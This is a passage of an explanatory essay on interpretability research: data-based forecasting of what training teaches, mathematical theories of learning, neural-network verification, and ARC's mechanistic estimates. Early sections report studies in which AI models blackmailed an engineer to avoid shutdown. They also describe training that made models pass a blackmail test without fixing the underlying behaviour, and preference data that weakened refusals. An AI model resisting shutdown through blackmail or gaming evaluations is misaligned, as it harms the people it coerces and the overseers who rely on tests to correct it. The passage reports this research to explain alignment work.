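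The study covers 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns that *every* text is a little about baking because every training example was. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that how readable a model is depends on the training method and on how researchers generate the data. The method is therefore useful for checking a narrowly tuned model from an unknown source, but less useful for a company's main model, whose training mixes many kinds of data. These results are also a reason to be careful with tools tested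 only on narrowly trained models.

### Which lessons carry over

In emergent misalignment, a model generalises too broadly from its training. Developers who try to teach good behaviour more often find that it generalises too little. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out.

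The obvious repair was to write thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on responses in which it behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then changed the responses so that the model still declined but also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%.

In the dataset that worked best, which was also the least like the test, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It brought the rate down to about 1%, matching the largest set of imitation dilemmas with roughly one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

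Training directly on cases similar to the dilemmas improved the score without improving the results of separate audits, so a low score was not enough by itself. Such training can leave developers worse off, because the test stops working while most of the problem remains. For example, after training on dilemmas that imitated the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The model trained on giving advice did better on both the dilemmas and the audits.

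Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. They suggest that when the model was given tools and a dramatic plot, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text about AIs in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. In another experiment, training on newly written stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

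These results are encouraging, but the researchers reached them by trying many versions of the data and explained afterwards why some worked. A dataset's effect also depends on the model being trained. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The two models ended up with different values.

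### Reading the data before training

If different models can learn different things from the same data, it makes sense to examine the data through the model that will be trained on them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this for preference data, which are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They run the pairs through the model before training it and find the features that differ reliably between preferred and rejected responses. They predict that training will strengthen or weaken these features. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the work, reports that such predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

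Most of the case studies use Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs. Training on it made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and the method traced this to pairs in which the preferred response accepts a fictional excuse for a dangerous question. The method also found patterns that nobody would have written a test for. One cluster of pairs rewards vivid stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Another rewards flattery, but only in reply to nonsensical questions about physics, so ordinary flattery tests showed almost no change.

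Once developers find that training teaches a model an unwanted trait, they can remove the examples that teach it, lower the reward for responses that show it, or steer the model towards the trait during training so that the model has less to learn. They can also ask for the trait in the training prompt and drop the request afterwards. Because the prompt elicits the trait, training is less likely to make it a general habit. The educational framing in the experiments on insecure code may have worked the same way.

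Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the data to check the method against a known answer. A model trained with altered examples for 5% of the prompts mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions. The method found the cause, and all four remedies substantially reduced the mentions of goblins. For more diffuse traits, removing the offending words was less reliable than the other three remedies.

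Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a forecast that requires less computation. They average the activations that a dataset produces, add that average to the activations of a model not yet trained on the dataset, and check the model's answers for biases. This steers the model with the data before the decision whether to train on them.

Goodfire sells tools based on its method, and none of its published case studies involves emergent misalignment, in which what a model learns is much less directly related to its training data than in the goblin example. Faults have also proved easier to find than to repair. Goodfire restored the safeguards that Dolci weakened while keeping the gains from training, but it only partly removed the flattery about physics and a habit of inventing web links.

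## Mathematical theories of training

Developers who forecast what a model will learn from a dataset are studying how the model trains rather than the weights that result. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argued that studying training is the right way to understand these networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who study that code come to understand it. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the millions of weights that training produces.

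### Short code, long weights

Lillicrap and Kording think a network that plays Go well must reflect the game's complexity. Their argument rests on how far a game can be compressed into rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. A few rules help, but the rules left out of any short list would still improve a player's game a good deal.

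Recognising objects also depends on facts that no principle implies, such as that balloons are usually rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. People have to learn these facts from the world, as a network does from its data. Researchers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but Lillicrap and Kording report that for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it is hard to get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to make sense of.

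Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain in a similar way. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a summary exists for complex abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, but each brain cell may be unique and affected by the animal's whole life.

All this is a stronger argument against a complete short account of a network than against a useful one. Nobody can condense an encyclopedia into a page, but it takes only one sentence to explain that its entries are in alphabetical order. Similarly, a network's knowledge may be incompressible even if the way it uses that knowledge is simple.

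Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, replied that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. People would understand the code better even if a model had 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights, so the code's brevity can't be the reason. Ierusalem and Senin think code is easier to understand because a programmer can always work out how a mistake in it affects everything else, which isn't always possible for a mistake in a network's design.

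Ierusalem and Senin want a description that covers every level of abstraction, leaves no surprises between the levels and survives new observations. Someone who understood networks this well could be told that the best model for a task has 100 layers and reply that 101 would be better. By that standard people understand very little, and Ierusalem and Senin remark that understanding is often a fiction. But their main objection is sound. The same code can produce a classifier of cats or of tumours, so a theory of training has to explain how the code and the data together lead to a particular structure.

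### Animals and plants first, canaries later

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, described training mathematically for a very simple kind of network, the deep linear network. It has hidden layers, but its units don't apply the usual nonlinear function. It can't compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't, but it learns differently because its output depends on products of weights.

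Take a single path with two weights, w₁ and w₂, so that its overall strength is a = w₁w₂, and suppose the data call for a strength of s. The gradient rule changes w₁ in proportion to w₂(s − a), and w₂ in proportion to w₁(s − a). If the two weights start equal, then in suitable units of time

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The strength grows slowly while it is close to zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at a₀, its value at time t is

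a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

Under the right conditions, a network with many inputs and outputs behaves like a collection of such paths, one for each mode of the data. A mode links a pattern of items to a pattern of properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table of numbers into such pairs, gives the modes and the strength s of each.

Here is a slightly extended version of the example that Saxe and colleagues use. The network receives the name of one of four living things (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. This table of facts has four modes:

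- all four items together, with s = √7, or about 2.65
- animals against plants, with s = √3, or about 1.73
- canary against salmon, with s = 1
- oak against rose, with s = 1

The figure for animals against plants can be checked by giving each animal ½ and each plant −½, then summing these numbers over the items that have each property. Moving gets 1, roots −1, flying and swimming ½ each, bark and petals −½ each, and growing 0. The squares of these sums add up to 3, so the strength is √3.

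If every mode starts at 0.001, the equation gives the following progress, as a share of each mode's final strength. The last column is the network's output for "the salmon can fly", which should be 0.

| Time | All four together | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | "The salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
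| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

The network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon, because the broader distinction accounts for more of the data. In between, it treats the two animals much alike, and because the canary can fly, the network's output for "the salmon can fly" rises before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer learns all the distinctions at the same pace, and the error never appears.

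The network learns to distinguish animals without being given the concept, because moving and having roots vary together across the items. People presumably have a word for animals for much the same reason. The theory can also predict when a category is too faint to learn. Suppose a category's properties each occur in 40% of its members, but 10% of the time otherwise, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. The network learns a category of 40 items and 40 properties, but not one of 35 and 35, which falls just below the threshold.

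The modes need not have familiar names, though. When the items form a ring, the modes are waves of increasing frequency, the same kind of pattern researchers found in the networks that add on a ring.

The names also apply to the modes, not the hidden units. The theory determines the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so a single unit usually responds to a mixture of modes. Two networks that start from different small random weights end up with different units, but the similarities between items are almost exactly the same in both. An auditor who labelled the units one by one would find both networks confusing, although both had learned the same four distinctions.

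### Putting the bend back

This exact solution requires linear units, which most practical networks do not have. It also assumes small starting weights, gradual learning, a squared error and uncorrelated inputs. The words of a sentence, however, are strongly correlated, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that language models usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy depends on the probability given to the correct next word.

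Some of the theory's conclusions may hold anyway. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words closer together in a taxonomy also tend to appear near each other in text. They derived that the strongest patterns in word representations should separate broad categories, and weaker ones should separate finer categories. They found this order in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, where one pattern separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. This is evidence about the representations after training, and doesn't show that Gemma learned the distinctions in that order.

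*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory of training to networks with rectifiers. For any input, the units whose rectifiers are on form a linear network. If the same units stay on for the same inputs throughout training, the mathematics of modes applies to each of these linear networks.

In one experiment, a network could solve its task either by computing the "exclusive or" of its first two inputs or by using a third input, whose value differed by 2Δ between the two answers. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how long each solution would take to learn, and found that the times are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82. Simulated networks switched from one solution to the other at about that value. When Δ was smaller, they learned "exclusive or" even though the third input alone would have been enough. Here the theory predicts which of two workable mechanisms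 training will produce, which could not be determined from the examples or from a perfect score.

The prediction relies on someone supplying the right pattern of active units, either by intuition or by analysing a trained network. The resulting modules can also be hard to name, even when the theory explains why. In a larger task, a network had to list an object's properties, some of which varied across three contexts. Each context-dependent module was active in two contexts and made errors that other modules cancelled, whereas an engineer might have built one module per context. Sharing units in this way made learning faster.

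Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied when a concept becomes a single direction in the space of activations, as many interpretability tools assume. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. The direction from "circle" to "square" may differ between red shapes and blue ones. Their measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide. After long training, the cosine in their linear network is

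α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly shape interacts with colour, relative to shape alone, in the inputs and in the targets. With values of 0.25 and 0.16, for example, α is 0.67, so a shape detector trained on red objects would transfer imperfectly to blue ones. Yang and colleagues also proved that rectifiers weaken the agreement in very wide networks, and found evidence of this in Gemma 4. A researcher looking for a concept may therefore do better to read the sums before the rectifier acts on them.

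### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. Their paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, identifies complexity as the main obstacle to a theory and presents five kinds of evidence that there are simple regularities beneath this complexity.

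Deep linear networks are an example of the first kind, simplified settings that mathematicians can solve exactly. Other such settings assume infinitely wide networks. Under one scaling of the network's output, the hidden activations hardly change during training, so the network fits the data without learning any features. Researchers call this the lazy case. If the output shrinks further as the width grows, the hidden layers adapt to the data, which researchers call the rich case.

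Researchers have also discovered simple laws by measurement. The network with a single weight from the introduction to training helps explain one of them. The curvature of its error is x², which is 4, and each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 4η, where η is the step size. If η were above 0.5, each step would overshoot by more than the last. In general, this happens when the curvature exceeds 2/η. When researchers train large networks on all their data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. The weights oscillate at this point, but the oscillations push them towards flatter regions, so training continues where a simple calculation would suggest it should break down.

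The fourth kind of evidence concerns settings such as the step size, which engineers have mostly chosen by trial and error. The best step size normally falls as a network gets wider. The theory of infinite width led to a scheme called μP, which rescales the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

Different networks often produce similar results. For instance, two image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If this is common, a theory might not need to treat every design separately. But researchers disagree about how similar networks are internally, because the answer depends on how they measure similarity.

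Most of this work aims to predict accurately how training goes on average rather than to prove worst-case guarantees. It describes coarse quantities like the overall error or the greatest curvature, much as a theory of gases describes pressure. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics shouldn't try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, but it could test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that features are directions in activation space and that each feature is relevant to only a few inputs. It could also explain why particular circuits form, as evolution explains why organisms have particular organs. Interpretability research, in turn,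 produces findings for learning mechanics to explain, such as the waves found in networks trained to add numbers.

### What a scaling law leaves out

The best-known regularity is the scaling law. For a given family of networks, the error on new data falls predictably as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computing. In its simplest form, with the amount of data D as the only limit, the law is

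L = c·D^(−α)

Here L is the average loss, and c and α are numbers fitted to earlier training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1 and the loss is 4.00 with one unit of data. The loss will then be 3.18 with ten units and 2.52 with a hundred. These points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A developer can extend the line to predict a loss of 2.00 with a thousand units before paying for that training run.

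Researchers have proposed many explanations for this pattern, but according to Simon and colleagues, none can reliably predict the exponent α in realistic settings before it is measured. For now, the law is an empirical description without an established theory to explain it.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show how the model will behave in a particular situation, because the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from 1% to 100%, its loss on those words falls from 4.6 to 0, but its average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which would be hard to notice on a graph. A model could therefore learn to add, or develop a rare and harmful behavior, while its loss still appeared to match the forecast.

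### Doubts about the theory

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds a stronger case that *some* theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer complains that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew. μP is the notable exception, but engineers could also have reached it by experiment or with toy models. The reviewer adds that engineers who train language models say academic theories of this kind have not helped them. Imbue's summary of the paper is more positive and reports that developers use μP in production-scale training, but Imbue employs Simon, so it is not a neutral source.

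For anyone who wants to explain a network, the review's most important objection is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one.

A few days later the reviewer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as one brilliant researcher's invention, but learned from further reading that it built on years of earlier work on infinitely wide networks. So at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and successful predictions. The reviewer still thinks it far from established that any theory will explain why large networks generalise, why particular designs work, or which features a network will learn.

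Simon and colleagues had anticipated some of these doubts. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that today's networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and most sciences took decades to develop. They agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but think theories of small pieces can be useful sooner. They also expect researchers to need several levels of description, with a kind of psychology of models above the physics and the biology.

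Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They answer that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply. The point about oversight would hold even if AI produced the theory by itself, as long as people could understand it.

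A commenter on the review suggests that learning theory has been of so little use for the largest models because most of the complexity is in the data. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons. Simon and colleagues say we need both a theory of data and a theory of learning. The reviewer isn't convinced that a theory of data would be any more useful, and points out that what a network generalises also depends on the network, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The example of the four living things supports the view that the data and the network both matter, because the data supplied the modes and the hidden layer made the network learn them in order.

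*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, November 2026) still described practice as far ahead of theory.

### Which explanations a theory of training can give

Of the four things people want from an explanation, theories of training have had the most success with answers to "what if" questions about training. They can estimate how the error will change if a developer uses ten times as much data, or how the order in which a network learns things will change if the starting weights are smaller. But they are little help in predicting what a finished model will do with an unusual request.

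Mathematical theories of training can supply names for what a network learns in simple cases, where the strongest patterns in the data are ones that people already talk about. Even then, a person has to recognise that a pattern separating canary and salmon from oak and rose is the distinction between animals and plants. For a pattern that nobody recognises, the theory would give its strength and the time needed to learn it, but not a name.

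It is hard to predict mathematically which procedure a network will learn. Jarvis and colleagues could predict whether a small network would use "exclusive or" or a shortcut because they had worked out both candidates in advance. Nobody could list the candidate procedures for a large language model beforehand.

Equations can describe the whole course of training for a deep linear network. For larger networks, researchers in learning mechanics deliberately give up a complete description in exchange for accurate averages. These averages don't distinguish between the equally good classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues describe, so researchers still have to examine individual networks.

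## Proofs and estimates about a single trained network

Theories of training mostly describe what networks do on average. To study one particular network, a mathematician can start from its trained weights and try to prove something about every input in some range, including untested ones.

Engineers call this formal verification. They often try to prove that no small change to a particular photograph changes the label a network gives it. A small change might mean that each number in the picture rises or falls by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture made of 150,528 such numbers has too many altered versions for a computer to try them all, so the program that looks for the proof, called a verifier, has to handle whole ranges of inputs at once.

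### Bounds and cases

The simplest way to do this is with interval bounds. Take the unit from the beginning, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and let each input move by up to 0.1 either way. All three weights are positive, so the sum is lowest when every input is at its lowest and highest when every input is at its highest:

lowest: 0.5 + 0.2·0.4 + 0.3·0.5 + 0.9·0 = 0.73

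highest: 0.5 + 0.2·0.6 + 0.3·0.7 + 0.9·0.2 = 1.01

Both sums are positive, so the rectifier doesn't change them, and the activation always lies between 0.73 and 1.01. (For a negative weight, the two ends of that input's range swap places.) The verifier computes a range like this for every unit in a layer, uses those ranges as inputs to the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest for any other label, the verifier has proved the property.

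Interval bounds are never wrong, but they can be too loose to be useful. Suppose both inputs to the difference network, r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁), lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each hidden sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each hidden activation lies between 0 and 0.2, and the bounds put the output between 0 and 0.4. The output never actually exceeds 0.2, because the two hidden units are never active at the same time. A verifier that uses only interval bounds could not prove that the output stays below 0.3.

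One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second hidden unit is off and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. But each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

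The other remedy is to write the bounds as formulas instead of numbers. Call the first hidden sum z, so that the second is −z. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, r(z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2, and r(−z) is at most (−z + 0.2)/2. When the verifier adds the two formulas, z cancels and leaves 0.2, the exact maximum, without any splitting. The leading verifiers combine the two remedies by calculating bounds of this kind, splitting a unit into cases only where the bounds are too loose, and then recalculating.

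### From 300 units to 138 million weights

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with linear constraints. Reluplex splits a unit into cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Checking one property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

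Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the thirteen competing tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Its results on four of the tasks show that size is only part of the difficulty:

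| Networks | Weights | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Some questions about VGGNet-16 allowed only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer task's designers removed the images that a basic method could verify. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly sixty times as many weights as VGGNet-16.

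Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, where ordinary training reaches about 95%. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would survive a change of up to two brightness steps. For a version trained to withstand eight steps, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

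Verifiers have faults too. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers from one tool and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it mostly with Anthropic's Claude over two months. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the winner. But the task's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked.

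### Requirements in terms of inputs

A verifier needs the requirement stated as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. This works well for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. An engineer who wants the system to issue no alert when the other aircraft is distant and slow can specify ranges for distance and speed, and the proof will then address what the engineer cares about.

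Image classifiers have a specification gap because their inputs are pixels, and nobody can write "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. The usual substitute is to require that the classifier give the same label to every image very close to a photograph that a person has already labelled. A proof of this property doesn't cover photographs that aren't close to one the engineers have checked, such as a photograph taken after the pedestrian has turned round.

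Some of the competition's tasks are meant to be closer to the designer's vocabulary. One concerns camera movements, which engineers can easily describe, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

Another approach uses a second network in place of the missing definition. In one task, a generator network draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one. This is close to a requirement an engineer would write, but it covers only the pictures the generator can draw. If the generator never draws fog, a proof gives no assurance about fog.

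The same problem arises with language. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask, so one task uses a small classifier that must recognise this question however the user words it. Its designers rewrote each example sentence in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier must then show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Each counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A user may also word the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

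### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Verifiers of this kind usually check a small region around one input and don't use any explanation of what the network's parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of its mechanism to keep the proof short.

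Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible sequences, so a computer can run each transformer on all of them and find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the transformers. This exhaustive check counts as a proof, but a very long one. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about a billion billion sequences.

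The network's attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as one that is smaller by 1. The number 12 therefore gets nearly twelve times as much weight as 10, and the largest number in a sequence usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

Because attention produces a weighted average, the network must be right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. A proof therefore needs to check only the simpler sequences. It can also treat all numbers well below the largest alike, because they get so little attention. For whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the most damaging value possible.

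| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder addition of worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The guarantee in the last row is so weak for the same reason that interval bounds were weak on the difference network. The calculation takes the worst case for two components separately, although no single input is the worst for both.

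When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention followed the size rule more exactly. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, without an auditor having to judge whether a label fits. A guarantee close to the true accuracy indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof indicates that the explanation is simple. But the grade covers only the property in the theorem, and Gross and colleagues learned nothing really new about these networks from the proofs.

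The method handled noise poorly. The attention in these networks depends on a product of four matrices, each consisting of a simple pattern plus a small amount of noise with no obvious structure. Replacing each matrix with its pattern shortens the proof, but the proof must then assume that the noise from all four matrices combines in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose to be a useful guarantee.

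A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cases are common in trained networks. As one alternative, they suggest estimating the typical case without a guarantee.

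### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, mainly studies mechanistic estimates, which are calculations of a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running the network on samples.

The average output of the difference network can be calculated exactly. If the inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their difference also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2. After the rectifier, each hidden unit averages √2/√(2π), or 0.564, so the output averages 1.128. An estimate made by running the network on 10,000 random pairs and averaging the outputs would typically be off by about 0.009.

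Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the sums in later layers no longer follow a bell curve and the units depend on one another. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they aren't. Unlike a proof, an estimate made this way can turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't have to assume that many small errors all push the result in the same direction.

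ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, equates an explanation of a trained network with a mechanistic estimate of its loss. The researchers score an explanation by comparing the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling given the same amount of computing. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, they average the errors over many versions of the network, made for example by adding noise to its weights. They conjecture that some method of estimation, given suitable advice about the network, can always do at least as well as sampling.

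Although sampling is easy, matching it with a calculation from the weights is an attractive goal because of rare events. A tester needs billions of runs to learn much about a failure that happens once in a billion uses, while the calculation doesn't depend on observing the failure.

ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". It is looking for an algorithm that produces estimates for large networks, and the intermediate steps need not mean anything to a person. They might be millions of unnamed correlations. The algorithm would supply one thing people want from an explanation, predictions in the form of averages, but not names for the parts or a procedure anyone could follow. The user would still have to specify which inputs to average over and what counts as a failure.

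### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time, updating their hidden units at each step from the new number and the units' previous activations.

The smallest of these has two hidden units and 10 weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. The researchers found weights by hand that do this perfectly. After the first number, x₀, the hidden units hold r(x₀) and r(−x₀). After the second, x₁, they hold r(x₁ − x₀) and r(x₀ − x₁), the same values as the hidden units of the difference network. Whichever unit is on shows which number is smaller.

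The trained network comes close to this but makes an error on about one in 13,000 pairs. To explain this error rate, the researchers rescaled the hidden units, which doesn't affect the output. They then showed that the difference between the two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. Both coefficients are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in.

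In four regions, comparing the coefficients shows that the network's answer is right. The other two regions lie around the line x₀ = x₁, where the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gives wrong answers only in a very thin wedge beside the line, where the two numbers are almost equal. The wedge covers 1/(2π · 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

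ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, of whether such an explanation gives full understanding. Each check in the explanation adds bits according to how unlikely its result was in advance, so an even chance adds one bit and a chance of 1 in 2,048 adds eleven. Here the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 22, for a total of 40. The researchers count a network as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. This number roughly measures how unlikely a random draw would be to produce weights as good. They think 40 bits of optimisation is plausible for this network.

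Checking the regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of its accuracy, which is 98.5%, roughly matched the result from sampling. This is the largest network they believe they more or less fully understand, and they are less sure about it than about the smaller one.

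The next network they worked on seriously has 432 weights and 16 hidden units. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its hidden units turned out to be fairly simple. One holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that. The others hold the largest number in the list with one particular entry left out, minus the latest number. These quantities are useful for the task. For example, if the list is 3, 7, 5, leaving out the 7 gives a maximum of 5, which is the second-largest number in the full list, while leaving out either of the others gives a maximum of 7.

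Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden units, and they could not match most of the trained network's units to it. The remaining eleven units have dense connections, and the small errors in the descriptions of the first five add up. The researchers could therefore describe part of the mechanism but couldn't use that description to estimate the accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in the collection.

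One reader soon took up the challenge and described four hidden units quite accurately with formulas that use the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network gets every list right if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero. A commenter asked whether the second reader's findings could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of just observing them. The second reader then worked out which rectifiers are on at each step, which reduces the rest of the calculation to linear algebra, and found that the network behaves quite differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Neither reader had completed an estimate of the accuracy when the exchange ended.

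A language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC therefore sees understanding networks trained on this task as practically a precondition for fully understanding a language model.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

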